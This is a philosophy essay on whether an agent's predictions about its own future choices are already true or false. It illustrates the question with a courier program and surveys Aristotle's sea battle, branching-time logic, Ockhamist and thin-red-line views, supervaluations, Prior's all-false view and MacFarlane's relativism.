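# Can an agent's predictions about its own future choices be true or false before it chooses?

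## The question, and what a truth value for a future choice would be

A future contingent is a statement about a future event that is neither inevitable nor impossible when someone makes the statement. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle over whether such a statement is already true or false, or becomes so only when the event happens or fails to happen. Their usual examples are mostly events the speaker does not control, such as battles, horse races and the weather. An agent's prediction about its own future choice adds a complication, because the agent also decides whether the prediction comes true.

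Suppose that at 9:00 a delivery program, the courier, writes the note "At 10:00 I will take the north road". At 10:00 it chooses between the north and south roads. Much depends on how it chooses, so the example has three versions.

The fixed-rule courier applies its rule to fixed inputs, such as a parcel list that it loaded at 8:30 and that nobody can now change, so at 9:00 only one outcome is possible. The random courier draws from a genuinely random source at 10:00, and it goes north in seven of the ten equally likely ways the morning can continue. The note-reading courier reads its own 9:00 note before it chooses, and the note affects its choice. Its programmers may have made it follow the note, do the opposite, or respond in a more complicated way.

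People often confuse three questions: whether there is a truth at 9:00 about which road the courier will take, whether the courier can know that truth, and whether it may use it in choosing. There is clearly a truth at 9:00 about the fixed-rule courier, but if its rule takes an hour to compute, the courier cannot know the answer before 10:00. The random courier can know that its chance of going north is 0.7, but it cannot learn more than that, and philosophers dispute whether there is a truth it is missing. For the note-reading courier, the problem is whether it can use the note as evidence. If it goes north because it reads "north" in the note, then a note with "south" in it would have turned out just as correct, so the note can hardly count as evidence of a choice the courier would have made anyway.

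### The sea battle

Aristotle raised the problem in chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione* (in English at the Internet Classics Archive). If one person says an event will happen and another denies it, and every statement is either true or false, then one of them is already right. If so, Aristotle reasons, the event cannot turn out otherwise. Since the same goes for any event, nothing would happen by chance, and there would be no point in deliberating or taking trouble. He thought this conclusion impossible, because deliberation and action do affect the future and some things could go either way. A coat that someone could cut in half, for example, may wear out first instead. His best-known example is a sea battle tomorrow, which may or may not take place.

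In this debate, "necessary" means inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, calling the battle necessary at a certain date means that nothing can prevent it at that date. An event can therefore become necessary over time. The admirals may be able to avoid the battle today, but nobody can once the ships are fighting.

Aristotle adds that events do not happen because somebody foretold them, and that it makes no difference whether anybody did. This is true of the random courier, whose draw at 10:00 has no connection with its note, but not of the note-reading courier, whose note is one of the causes of what it does. Much of what is peculiar to predictions about one's own choices arises because the prediction can help cause the choice.

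### Bivalence and excluded middle

Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Excluded middle is the principle that "p or not p" is true for every statement p. A person can reject bivalence for the courier's note and still hold that the courier will either go north or not. Aristotle seems to do something like this when he writes that a sea battle must either take place tomorrow or not, though neither outcome is necessary.

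An either-or statement can be true when neither half is, under a rule the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1966. The rule counts a statement as true now if it would be true in every way things may still turn out. The first half of "it will go north or it will not" is true on seven of the random courier's ten continuations, and the second half is true on the other three. The whole statement is therefore true at 9:00, though neither half has a truth value. Under this rule, the truth value of an "or" statement no longer depends only on the truth values of its parts. "The courier will go north or it will not" is true, while "the courier will go north or it will rain" may be neither true nor false, even though neither half of either statement is true yet.

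Writers use these names differently. In *Fatalism and False Futures in De Interpretatione 9*, Carter defines excluded middle as the principle that either p is true or not-p is true. That is a stronger claim, and someone who thinks the note has no truth value at 9:00 has to reject it.

Scholars also disagree about what Aristotle concluded. On the oldest reading, Carter reports, future contingents have no truth value until the event occurs or fails to occur. The ancient commentators Ammonius and Boethius took Aristotle to mean that each such statement is true or false but not "definitely" so. Carter objects that Aristotle never speaks of statements as definitely or indefinitely true, and defends a third reading, on which "there will be a sea battle" and "there will not be a sea battle" are both false today. Modern writers who speak of the Aristotelian solution usually mean the oldest reading.

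A prediction's probability does not give it a truth value. Aristotle grants that one of two opposed predictions may be more likely than the other without actually being true. The courier's note has a 70% chance of proving correct, which is compatible with every view of whether it is true at 9:00.

### The tree of possible futures

Most logicians now picture time as a branching tree, an idea that goes back to a letter Saul Kripke, then seventeen, wrote to Arthur Prior on 3 September 1958 about Prior's book *Time and Modality*. Ploug and Øhrstrøm (2012) published the letter in *Branching time, indeterminism and tense logic*. Kripke suggested that if the future is undetermined, time should perhaps be a tree rather than a line. Lines run from the present, point 0, to several possible next moments, points 1, 2 and 3, then from point 1 to points 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Each point starts a smaller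 tree, which represents the present and future as they would be if that moment were reached.

The random courier's tree has a single trunk up to 10:00 and then ten branches. A history is one complete course of events through the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) describes the standard version, in which histories branch only toward the future, so each moment has one past and may have many futures. Something is settled at a moment if it is the same on every history through that moment. The courier's road is not settled at 9:00, but it is settled by 10:01 and remains so.

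The branches represent what can still happen, not what anyone is unsure of. A fixed-rule courier that hasn't yet worked out its answer may be completely uncertain which road it will take, but its tree has no fork at 10:00.

Kripke's drawing does not mark which branch the courier will follow. Philosophers disagree about whether to add such a mark, and that disagreement is a large part of the dispute over whether a prediction about the choice can be true or false beforehand.

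### What would make the note true at 9:00

At 10:05, with the courier on the north road, anyone can look back and call the note correct. The dispute is over whether it already had a determinate truth value at 9:00, meaning that it was true or false as things stood then. The way people ordinarily speak suggests that it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who predicts in 1972 that the horse Red Rum will win the next year's Grand National. Most people would want to say he was already right in 1972, although he could not have known it and the win was not inevitable.

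Aristotle's reasoning probably rests on a stricter idea, that a statement is true at a time only if the state of the world at that time makes it true. By this standard, "the courier will go north" is true at 9:00 only if something already in place at 9:00 makes it true. The fixed-rule courier's rule and parcel list do this, but the random courier has nothing that does. The strict idea also causes trouble for statements about the past. If a dinosaur once stood on this spot and left no trace, nothing in the present state of the world makes it true that it did, yet few people would conclude that it is no longer true.

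One alternative is that the note's truth depends on what happens at 10:00, the time the note is about. Which account a person prefers tends to correlate with whether she thinks future events are as real as present ones, a question that logic alone does not decide.

### From "already true" to "inevitable"

The argument that brings the matter to a head is old. Diodorus Cronus, a generation after Aristotle, had a version whose intermediate steps have not survived. Richard of Lavenham discussed one in about 1380, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* restates it without the theology. Applied to the random courier at 9:00, it runs like this:

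1. At 10:00 either the courier will go north or it will not go north.
2. If it will go north, then it was already true at 8:00 that it would.
3. Whatever was the case in the past is now necessary. Nobody can now arrange for 8:00 to have been different.
4. So if the courier will go north, it is now necessary that it was true at 8:00 that it would.
5. It cannot have been true at 8:00 that the courier would go north unless the courier does go north, and whatever must follow from something unpreventable is itself unpreventable.
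6. So if the courier will go north, nothing can now prevent it.
7. By the same reasoning, if the courier will not go north, nothing can now make it do so.
8. So one of the two outcomes is already inevitable.

The conclusion contradicts the description of the random courier, which has ten continuations open to it at 9:00. Anyone who thinks such a device is possible must therefore find a fault in the argument's steps. The conclusion is correct for the fixed-rule courier, but only because the rule and the inputs already leave one road open, not because of the argument. Carter reserves "fatalism" for the doctrine that infers inevitability from truth, and "determinism" for the one that infers it from causes.

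This version of the argument avoids the modal fallacy that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, undermines the related argument from foreknowledge. The fallacy is to infer from "necessarily, if the note is true, the courier goes north" that "if the note is true, the courier necessarily goes north." Todd and Fischer, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on fatalism, reply that the best form of the argument does not make this mistake. If it was true a thousand years ago that you would buy their book, they argue, you are a thousand years too late to stop its having been true. Similarly, the courier is an hour too late to stop the note's having been true. Step 3 introduces this necessity explicitly, as a premise about the past. The argument would be fallacious without that premise, but since it is included, a critic has to explain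 what is wrong with it.

Todd and Fischer also note that few philosophers reject the principle in step 5, that one has no choice about what necessarily follows from something one has no choice about. Most of the dispute is about steps 1 and 3. In Prior's notation, P(x) means "x hours ago it was the case that", F(x) means "in x hours it will be the case that", and □ means "it is now settled that". Step 3 is then an instance of

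P(x)p → □P(x)p

and step 1 an instance of

F(x)p ∨ F(x)~p.

The second formula, which logicians call future excluded middle, is stronger than excluded middle. Excluded middle implies only that either the courier will go north or it is not the case that the courier will go north. Future excluded middle replaces the second alternative with a definite outcome, that it will be the case that the courier does not go north.

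People who think the note is already true or false accept step 1 but deny that step 3 holds in general. They follow William of Ockham, who held that "it was true at 8:00 that the courier would go north at 10:00" is about 8:00 only in its wording, and so is not fixed in the way the past is. Todd and Fischer say that by far the most popular reply to the fatalist is to deny that earlier truths take away choice.

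The alternative is an open-future view, on which no future contingent is true before the event. Its defenders disagree about which step of the fatalist's argument fails. Jan Łukasiewicz, who gave such statements a third truth value, rejects step 1. Prior, who counted them all false, rejects steps 1 and 2. Richmond Thomason keeps step 1 but gives up bivalence, using van Fraassen's rule. On his view, it is true at 9:00 that the courier will go north or will not, but neither half is true yet, so the fatalist cannot reason from either one.

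### Predicting, intending and planning

The eight steps apply to a storm at 10:00 just as they do to a choice. The two cases differ in what an agent can be doing when it writes "I will take the north road".

A courier who says "I will go north" may be making a prediction, which is a claim of fact that rests on evidence. If the courier then goes south, the claim was mistaken. Other people can make the same prediction, and a dispatcher who has watched the courier every morning for a year may make it more reliably than the courier does.

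The courier may instead be expressing an intention, a commitment to act. Suppose that writing the note also reserves the north road and starts the loading of the van for that route. If a flood then closes the road, the courier has failed to carry out its intention, but it need not have got any fact wrong. The dispatcher cannot form this intention for the courier, however well she predicts what it will do. People's intentions and predictions can also differ. A smoker who has failed to quit ten times can sincerely intend to stop and still think he probably won't, and a man can predict that he will fall asleep in the afternoon meeting without intending to.

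A plan puts intentions and expectations in order, so that later steps depend on earlier ones. The plan "North road at 10:00, parcel at the mill by 10:40, back over the bridge before it closes at noon" contains three things the courier intends to do and one it only expects, the closing of the bridge. The 10:40 entry makes sense only if the courier takes the north road at 10:00. It isn't obvious from the words whether the 10:00 entry is a prediction, a commitment or a working assumption.

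Philosophers have taken four main positions on notes like the courier's. Some hold that the note is already true or false at 9:00, although the choice is not inevitable and the courier may be unable to know which. Others hold that no prediction about an open choice is true until the agent chooses. A third view, which descends from Elizabeth Anscombe's and David Velleman's work on intention, holds that an agent makes its prediction true by adopting it, and can know what it will do because it is the one deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that an agent can predict its own choice, or even put a probability on it, while it is still deciding, even if an onlooker can.

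## The view that the prediction is already true or false

A person can hold that the courier's 9:00 note is already true or false for either of two reasons. A determinist thinks that the state of the world at 9:00 leaves only one road possible, so whether the note is true is already settled. An Ockhamist, who follows William of Ockham, thinks that both roads are possible but that the courier will in fact take one of them, so a note naming that road is already true even though its truth isn't settled. Only the Ockhamist thinks that predictions about future contingents are already true or false, since a determinist thinks there are no future contingents.

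### When the program and its inputs fix the choice

The fixed-rule courier is the easy case. Its code and parcel list already make the note true at 9:00, much as the product of 17 and 23 is already 391 before anyone multiplies them.

This view troubles people because the courier seems to have nothing left to decide. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, the physicist Rovelli (2024) addresses this worry with the example of a laptop that plays chess. As long as the battery is charged and the laptop doesn't break down, each move follows from the position of the pieces and the opponent's play. But the laptop cannot store every possible game, so it has to work out its move by examining the alternatives, following how the game might continue after each, and comparing the results using weights it has learned.

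Rovelli considers whether the laptop's move is already determined before the laptop computes it, and calls the question ill posed. Only one result is possible, so in one sense the move is determined. But the calculation also determines the move, and the laptop would not make one without it, so it still has to calculate. The move can depend on both the past and the calculation, because the past fixes the move through the calculation.

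This is a good answer to the worry about pointlessness, but it doesn't show that the question about truth is ill posed. Rovelli's two senses of "determined" are compatible. The statement "the laptop will move its bishop" can be true before the calculation starts, even though the calculation brings about the move.

Rovelli also says that the future is open from the perspective of a deliberating agent, in the sense that the agent deliberates by comparing possible futures. This openness differs from a fork in Kripke's tree. The many branches in the laptop's search are moves it considers, and given its program and the position, it will reject all but one.

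The laptop's next move is fixed once the opponent has moved, but its tenth move from now also depends on what the opponent does in between. Similarly, the courier's code and parcel list settle its choice by 9:00 only because its inputs closed at 8:30. If it read traffic reports until 9:55, its choice would be settled by 9:00 only if the traffic were too. Determinism about choices in general therefore requires both the agent and the world around it to be deterministic. Rovelli doubts that human beings are deterministic systems, if only because of quantum physics. Anyone who shares this doubt but still thinks predictions about human choices are already true or false needs Ockham's reason for thinking so.

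### Past truths that depend on the future

Ockham wanted to hold both that God knows what people will do and that they are free to do otherwise. Malpass and Wawer (2012), in *A future for the thin red line*, read him as saying that there is a "plain will", stronger than "might" and weaker than "must". If God knows that you will sin tomorrow, you could still refrain, but you will sin. Similarly, the random courier might go either way at 10:00, but there is one way it will go.

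Ockham replied to the fatalist that some past-tense truths are partly about the future. Malpass and Wawer give the example "That was my last cigarette," which is true only if the speaker never smokes again. If every past-tense truth were now necessary, and this sentence were true, it would be necessary that the speaker never smokes again, even though the speaker still seems able to.

Philosophers now call a fact that is wholly about the past a hard fact, and a past fact that depends on the future a soft fact. By 9:30 it is a hard fact that the courier wrote the word "north" at 9:00, and nothing the courier does can change that. If it is also a fact that the prediction was correct, that fact is soft. The fatalist's premise that the past is now necessary holds only for hard facts.

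It may look as if the Ockhamist has invented this exception to escape the argument. The cigarette suggests otherwise, since the sentence is perfectly ordinary and nobody takes it to describe something already beyond the smoker's control. Arthur Prior, who did not accept the view himself, also found an exact way to state it. In his Ockhamist system a statement is true or false at a moment m on a history h that passes through m:

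- F(x)p is true at m on h if p is true on h at the moment x hours after m.
- P(x)p is true at m on h if p is true on h at the moment x hours before m.
- □p is true at m on h if p is true at m on every history through m.

At 9:00, "In one hour it will take the north road" is true on the random courier's seven northbound histories and false on the other three. The same is true of "An hour ago it was the case that in two hours it would take the north road", because evaluating it means going back along a history to 8:00 and then forward along the same history to 10:00. This statement is therefore not settled, although it is in the past tense. By contrast, "An hour ago the courier was in the depot" has the same truth value on all ten histories, because they share everything up to 9:00.

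The fatalist's premise, P(x)p → □P(x)p, holds whenever the truth of p does not depend on the future, and can fail when it does. Future excluded middle still holds, because on each history the courier either goes north or does not.

### Adding the actual history

Prior's clauses do not yet make the note true or false at 9:00, because they leave open which history counts.

John Burgess suggests that the relevant history is the one we think will happen. Malpass and Wawer answer with an example. Samantha bets on a horse and says that it will win, thinking of a history in which it does. The horse comes last. On Burgess's suggestion she spoke the truth, yet the bookmaker rightly refuses to pay. If her friend Jonny had said that the horse would not win, thinking of a history in which it loses, he would also have spoken the truth, even though they would have been contradicting each other.

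Nuel Belnap and his co-authors instead compare "the coin will land heads" to "x is brindle", which has no truth value until somebody says what x is. Malpass and Wawer object that being told that x is brindle is useless, whereas being told by someone you trust that the coin will land heads is enough to bet on. Belnap's group explain the difference by the commitment a speaker makes in predicting, since later events will vindicate or discredit her. Malpass and Wawer think this changes the subject from whether a prediction is true to what people do when they make one.

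For the note to be true or false at 9:00, and not just relative to a particular history, Kripke's tree needs a mark on the one history that represents what actually happens. Belnap and Mitchell Green, who reject the idea, named it the thin red line in 1994. The courier's note is then true at 9:00 if the courier goes north on the marked history. Nobody can tell at 9:00 which history is marked, so they have to wait to find out whether the note is true.

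Some critics, including Richmond Thomason and John MacFarlane, think that marking one branch means giving up the idea that the future is really undetermined. Malpass and Wawer reply that the mark removes no branches. The courier still has ten histories open to it at 9:00, and "it will go north, though it might not" is consistent. Similarly, even if you are in fact going to win the lottery, it does not follow that you must. The reply seems right about consistency, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has shown the theory to be inconsistent. Explaining what the mark stands for in the world is harder.

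### What would be the future at a moment that never occurs?

Belnap and Green's best-known objection concerns the parts of the tree that are not on the line. They consider someone who says that a coin will come up heads, but that it could come up tails, and that in that case it will come up tails again, though it could come up heads the second time. The second "will" seems to be about what happens after the first toss comes up tails, which by the speaker's own account never occurs.

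Suppose the line takes the courier north, and that on the south road there is a ferry it might catch. If there is only one line, and "will" always refers to it, then a moment on the south road has no future for "will" to refer to. "It will catch the ferry" and "it will miss the ferry" are both false there, and so is even "it will either catch the ferry or not".

The obvious remedy is to give every moment a line of its own. Write TRL(t) for the whole history, past and future, that is marked for the moment t. Belnap and Green argued that two conditions should hold:

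1. t lies on TRL(t).
2. If t₁ is earlier than t₂, then TRL(t₁) = TRL(t₂).

These conditions rule out branching. Let a be the moment at 9:00, n the moment at 10:00 when the courier is on the north road, and s the moment at 10:00 when it is on the south road. Since a is earlier than both n and s, all three have the same line by condition 2. By condition 1, n and s both lie on that line. But no history contains both n and s, so the tree cannot fork.

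The second condition is much stronger than the view needs. A weaker one is enough:

2′. If t₁ is earlier than t₂, and t₂ lies on TRL(t₁), then TRL(t₁) = TRL(t₂).

If the line for 9:00 goes north, n has that same line and s has a different one, so the two no longer have to share a line. Belnap himself later accepted the weaker condition as a plausible alternative.

The weakening has a cost. Consider the inference "q, so it was going to be that q", or in symbols

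q → P(x)F(x)q.

Let q be "the courier is on the south road", which is true at s. To check at s whether q was going to be true, we go back an hour to 9:00 and then forward an hour along the line for 9:00. That line leads to n, where the courier is on the north road. So q is true at s, but an hour earlier q was not going to be true. The inference from "q is true" to "an hour ago, q was going to be true" therefore fails off the actual line.

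The case for saying that predictions are already true relies on how people talk afterwards. When Red Rum has won the Grand National, people say that the man who predicted it was right, and if another horse had won, they would have said the same of anyone who predicted that. A logic in which this way of talking is sound only at moments that actually occur therefore looks arbitrary.

MacFarlane has discussed a repair. One takes the line for the moment at which the sentence is being considered and uses Prior's clauses along it throughout, instead of looking up a new line at every step. At s, one goes back to 9:00 and then forward along the line for s, which leads to s again. The inference is then valid everywhere. As a result, "it will go south" is false at 9:00, while at s it is true that an hour ago the courier was going to go south. An Ockhamist should welcome this odd-sounding result, because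 if the courier had gone south, it would have been true all along that it would.

Philosophers disagree about whether a moment that never occurs has a line of its own. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina would have said that it does, because he held that God knows what each free person would do in any circumstances, including those that never arise. *Molinism and the Thin Red Line* (2012) uses Belnap and Green's argument against the combination of Molina's view with branching time. Malpass and Wawer say that such a moment has no line. In their view, the passage of time resolves what was open, and no amount of time will resolve a coin toss that nobody made. If you hold a fair coin and never flip it, neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true. If the coin has heads on both sides, "it would have landed heads" is true, because it holds on every history.

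After trying several versions with logical flaws, they settle on a mixed rule. At a moment on the line, which is the history that actually happens, a prediction is true if it comes true on the line. At any other moment, it is true only if it comes true on every possible history from there. Suppose the courier in fact goes north. Had it gone south, it would certainly have either caught or missed the ferry, but if that was a matter of chance, there is no truth about which would have happened.

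This choice seems simpler, since it doesn't require a great many facts about what would have happened by chance. In any case, Belnap and Green's objection doesn't undermine the courier's own note, because the courier writes it at a moment that does occur, and the line runs through that moment.

### The truth depends on the choice

Aristotle feared that deliberation would be pointless if predictions were already true. The Ockhamist's best reply is that this gets the dependence backwards. If the 9:00 note is correct, it is correct because the courier goes north at 10:00.

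If the courier takes the north road at 10:00 and logs it at 10:05, the log entry is true because of what the courier did, and nobody thinks its truth made the courier do it. The Ockhamist says the same of the note, which was written an hour before the choice but is about the same event and is made true by it in the same way.

On this account the courier can't change the note from true to false. The courier can still take the south road, but if it did, the note would have been false from the start. Alvin Plantinga has defended the idea that future events can influence the past in this very limited sense. The choice doesn't alter any physical trace, including the ink on the note.

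Rovelli's laptop shows that the point holds even if the choice is determined. The laptop still needs to calculate because its move, though already determined, depends on the calculation. Similarly, even if it is already true that I will go north, I still need to think about it if thinking is how I come to choose. My thinking is then also how the prediction comes to have been true. The random courier doesn't think, but its draw at 10:00 plays the same part.

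The note-reading courier complicates this without refuting it. Its choice depends on what is written in the note, and whether the note is correct depends on its choice. The presence of the word "north" on the page is a hard fact at 9:30 and can help cause what happens next, while the word's correctness is a soft fact and causes nothing. But because the word can influence the choice, the courier may be unable to use a truth in deciding even when it can know that truth.

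### Eternalism

Eternalism is the view that past, present and future events all exist. Slavov (2025), in *Eternalism and Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, contrasts it with presentism, the view that only present things exist, and with the growing block view, which holds that past and present things exist but future things do not. For the eternalist, "now" works like "here" in that it picks out the speaker's position without distinguishing what is real from what isn't. On this view, next week's winning lottery numbers exist and are definite, although we can't read them yet.

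An eternalist can easily say that the thin red line represents the events that exist. If the courier's going north at 10:00 exists as much as its loading at 8:30 does, there is an event for the note to be true of. Hilary Putnam similarly argued in 1967 that a statement about a definite physical event is true or false wherever and whenever the event occurs relative to the speaker.

A future event can exist without being inevitable. Slavov points out that philosophers since Richard Montague in the 1960s have combined eternalism, which says that future events exist, with indeterminism, which says that the laws and earlier events don't fix everything that happens. The courier's northward trip can exist at 10:00 even if nothing at 9:00 made it inevitable. Slavov adds that laws that leave the future open might leave the past open too, in which case indeterminism would give no more reason to deny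 that future events exist than to deny that past events do.

The usual argument for eternalism is that relativity has no universal present to divide what exists from what does not yet exist. Rovelli accepts that there is no such present and rejects presentism for that reason. He says the question "What is happening now on a distant star?" has no single answer, because a stretch of that star's history, perhaps centuries long, is neither past nor future for us. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that reality is a static block in which nothing really happens. Relativity rules out a common clock, but each process still unfolds along its own time. Rovelli is objecting to the picture of a frozen world, which an eternalist does not need. Still, it would be premature to say that physics has established eternalism.

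Quantum mechanics is a further source of disagreement. Anthony Sudbery, whom Slavov discusses, argues that statements about the future in general are neither true nor false, but have truth values between 0 and 1. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own branch of reality. If the random courier's source is a quantum device, the courier goes north in some branches and south in others, and eternalism alone does not determine which of these trips "the courier will go north" is about.

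One solution is to treat the worlds as separate all along, so that each contains a single complete history and "actual" means "in the speaker's own world". Each note then has one truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar theory inspired by Leibniz, in which histories are parallel lines that match exactly up to a point and then diverge. The drawback is that nothing really branches. The courier on each line has only one future, and "it could have gone south" means that the courier goes south on some other line that matches this one until 10:00. MacFarlane objects that the future is then no longer open.

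### Could anything at 9:00 make the note true?

The main objection to the Ockhamist is that a truth needs something to make it true. Two worlds could have the same laws and match in every detail until 10:00, when the random courier goes north in one and south in the other. On the Ockhamist's view, the note "north" was true at 9:00 in the first world and false at 9:00 in the second, although nothing about the worlds at 9:00 could account for the difference. Critics conclude that if it was true at 9:00 that the courier would go north, something at 9:00 must have made it true, and that this would have to be a hard fact. The past would then be fixed after all, and the fatalist's argument would succeed.

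The Ockhamist accepts the description of the two worlds but denies that it is a problem. The note is about 10:00, so what makes it true or false is what happens at 10:00, when the worlds differ. Other descriptions work the same way. A cigarette that turns out to be someone's last may be physically identical to one that doesn't, because the difference lies in whether the person smokes again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Ockhamist as holding that what makes a statement true may itself be a soft fact.

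The strength of this reply depends on a person's view of time. An eternalist can say that the 10:00 event exists and is the ground. A presentist, who thinks that only the present exists, cannot appeal to that event. If she wants the note to be true at 9:00, she has to say either that it is simply a fact that the courier will go north, with nothing further that makes it so, or that a statement about the future needs only a ground that will exist. She can point out that she needs to say something similar about past events that have left no traces. Her opponent can answer that those events did happen, while the courier's choice has not happened yet. The objection therefore has force against a presentist, but little against an eternalist who believes in a single future.

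In *Foreknowledge and Free Will Revisited*, Engelberg (2026) argues from physics that someone can know a future event without relying on conditions that determine it. He considers two electrons prepared so that their spins, measured along the same axis, always come out opposite. Alice measures one and Bob the other, too far apart for a signal to pass between the two measurements. If Alice finds "up", she knows that Bob's result is "down". Under relativity, the order of such measurements depends on the observer's motion, and for some observers Alice's comes first. According to those observers, Alice knows Bob's result before he gets it. Yet on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the history accessible to Bob's electron determines that result.

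If that is right, a critic cannot just assume that a knowable truth about the future must rest on something that already fixes the event. But Engelberg's case gives the Ockhamist limited support. He assumes without argument that future events can be contingent and that someone can foreknow them. His result also depends on the standard interpretation and would not carry over to a deterministic one. Moreover, observers can disagree about whether Alice's measurement or Bob's comes first, because hers lies outside the causal past of his. They will all agree that what happens at the courier's depot at 9:00 comes before the courier's choice at 10:00, because it lies inside that choice's causal past. Nothing at the depot supports the courier's note in the way that Alice's electron supports her prediction, so someone who thinks the random courier's note is already true can ground its truth only in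 the choice at 10:00.

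## The view that nothing about the choice is true until it is made

Arthur Prior rejected the Ockhamist's claim that a choice at 10:00 already makes a note true at 9:00. If something is the work of a free agent, he wrote in *Some Free Thinking about Time*, "it wasn't going to be the case until that agent decided that it was." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prior thought that a free choice is unknowable, even to God, until the person makes it, and that nothing could make a statement about the choice true beforehand.

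Other philosophers reach the same view without relying on freedom. In *Future Contingents and Relative Truth* (2003), MacFarlane argues from symmetry. The random courier writes its 9:00 note on all ten of its histories. The note proves correct on seven and incorrect on three, and nothing about the writing of the note makes it about one history rather than another. In *Précis of The Open Future*, which summarizes his 2021 book, Patrick Todd argues that we can do without the brute facts an Ockhamist needs, which are facts about what will happen that neither present conditions nor the laws of nature explain. In his view, several histories may still occur, and none of them is the one that will. He doesn't base this on a general rule that every truth needs a ground in what exists, because that rule would also threaten truths about the past.

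These philosophers agree that the random courier's note is not true at 9:00, but they disagree about what it is instead. The table gives their answers. It also gives the answer from *Will done Better* (Cariani and Santorio 2017), whose theory of the word "will" is compatible with an open future but doesn't require one.

| Account | "It will go north" | "It will go south" | "It will go north or it will go south" |
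|---|---|---|---|
| Third value (Łukasiewicz) | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |
| Supervaluations (Thomason) | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | true |
| All-false view (Prior, Todd) | false | false | false |
| Relativism (MacFarlane), assessed at 9:00 | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | true |
| Relativism, assessed at 10:05 from the north road | true | false | true |
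| Selection (Cariani and Santorio), if the future is open | indeterminate | indeterminate | true |

### Statements that are neither true nor false

To defend indeterminism, Jan Łukasiewicz added a third truth value, "undetermined", to true and false in the 1920s and 30s. If we rank the values from false through undetermined to true, an "or" statement takes the higher value of its two parts and an "and" statement takes the lower. "Not" exchanges true and false and leaves undetermined as it is. "It will go north" and "it will go south" are both undetermined at 9:00, so "it will go north or it will go south" is undetermined too. This is awkward, since the courier has no other road to take. Prior pointed out that it also conflicts with Aristotle, who says that the either-or statement about the sea battle is true today.

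Changing the rules or adding more values would not help. MacFarlane gives a version of an argument that Prior published in 1953, which we can restate with two random couriers, A and B, of identical design. "A will go north" and "B will go north" must have the same value at 9:00. If the value of an "or" statement depends only on the values of its parts, then "A will go north or A will not go north" must have the same value as "A will go north or B will not go north." But only the second statement can turn out wrong, which will happen if A goes south and B goes north.

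Richmond Thomason avoids this by applying van Fraassen's rule to the tree. A statement is then true at 9:00 if it is true on every history through 9:00, and false if it is false on every one. "A will go north or A will not go north" is true on every history, but the statement about A and B is false on some.

Critics say that the rule distorts the meaning of "or", since it lets an "or" statement be true when neither part is. MacFarlane (2007), in *Truth in the Garden of Forking Paths*, replies that "or" keeps its usual meaning on each history, where the whole is true exactly when at least one part is. He compares this to "x is even or x is odd", which holds for every whole number x, although "x is even" has no truth value until x has a value.

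Another objection, from Timothy Williamson, is that supervaluations invalidate a natural way of reasoning, in which we suppose something, draw a conclusion from it, and then assert the conditional. On Thomason's theory, "it will go north" is true at 9:00 only if the courier goes north on every history, in which case it is also settled that it will. So the inference from "it will go north" to "it is settled that it will go north" never leads from a truth to something untrue. Yet the conditional "if it will go north, it is settled that it will" isn't true, because on each of the seven northbound histories the first half is true and the second is false.

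MacFarlane answers that an inference can be safe when it starts from something we have asserted but unsafe when it starts from something we have only supposed. When we suppose that the courier will go north, we consider the northbound histories, and on those histories nothing is settled yet. This restriction complicates the logic, but it also shows where the fatalist's argument fails. The fatalist needs both "if it will go north, nothing can now prevent it" and the matching conditional about the other outcome, and on Thomason's theory neither is true.

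### Statements that are all false

Prior preferred to keep two truth values. In the system he favored, which he called Peircean after C. S. Peirce, F(x)p is true at a moment if p is true x hours later on *every* history through that moment, and false otherwise. "It will go north" and "it will go south" are therefore both false at 9:00, because seven histories go north and three go south.

This sounds like a contradiction until we separate two places where "not" can stand. Let n be "the courier goes north".

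- ~F(1)n, "it is not the case that it will go north", is true, because the courier does not go north on every history.
- F(1)~n, "it will be the case that it does not go north", is false, because the courier does go north on some histories.

The denial of "it will go north" is ~F(1)n, not F(1)~n. Each statement is therefore still either true or false, and "it will go north or it is not the case that it will go north" is still true. Future excluded middle, F(1)n ∨ F(1)~n, is false. The position of "or" matters in the same way. The courier goes north or south on every history, so "it will be the case that it goes north or south" is true, but "it will go north or it will go south" is false.

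This approach is simple, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Prior's system lacks a plain "will", such as Ockham's, that falls between "may" and "must". Prior's "will" is as strong as "must", so a courier that writes "I will take the north road" is in effect saying that no other road is possible.

Todd defends a modern version of the view, and he thinks supervaluationists unknowingly commit themselves to an actual future. Suppose a lottery has two tickets and there are two possible histories, one for each winner. The supervaluationist accepts that ticket 1 will win or ticket 2 will win. She must also accept that there is a ticket that will win, though she cannot truly say of either ticket that it will win. By the same reasoning, she accepts that there is a history that will be the actual one, which she set out to avoid. Todd accepts only that it will be the case that some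 ticket wins.

MacFarlane answers in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False* that the supervaluationist never relies on a history that will be the actual one. Like Todd, she consults all the histories to decide whether a sentence is true at 9:00, and she disagrees with him only about what "will" means. Todd and MacFarlane each seem partly right, because "There is a history that will be the actual one" is true on her rule, but no particular history makes it true. Whether she believes in an actual future depends on how much one reads into "there is".

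### Truth that depends on when one asks

MacFarlane's own theory starts from two reactions to the same statement. At a time when a sea battle may or may not happen the next day, Jake says that there will be one. At that point, it seems wrong to call his statement true and wrong to call it false. The next day, during the battle, Sally tells him that what he asserted turned out to be true, and she seems to be right too.

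Most philosophers have thought that these reactions conflict, because they assume that an utterance's truth value doesn't depend on who assesses it or when. MacFarlane rejects that assumption. In his theory, a statement made at one moment is true as assessed from a later one if it is true on every history that passes through both.

All ten histories pass through 9:00, so the random courier's note is neither true nor false when assessed at that time. The note is true when assessed at 10:05 from the north road, because only the seven northbound histories count by then. It would have been false if the courier had gone south, since only the other three would have counted.

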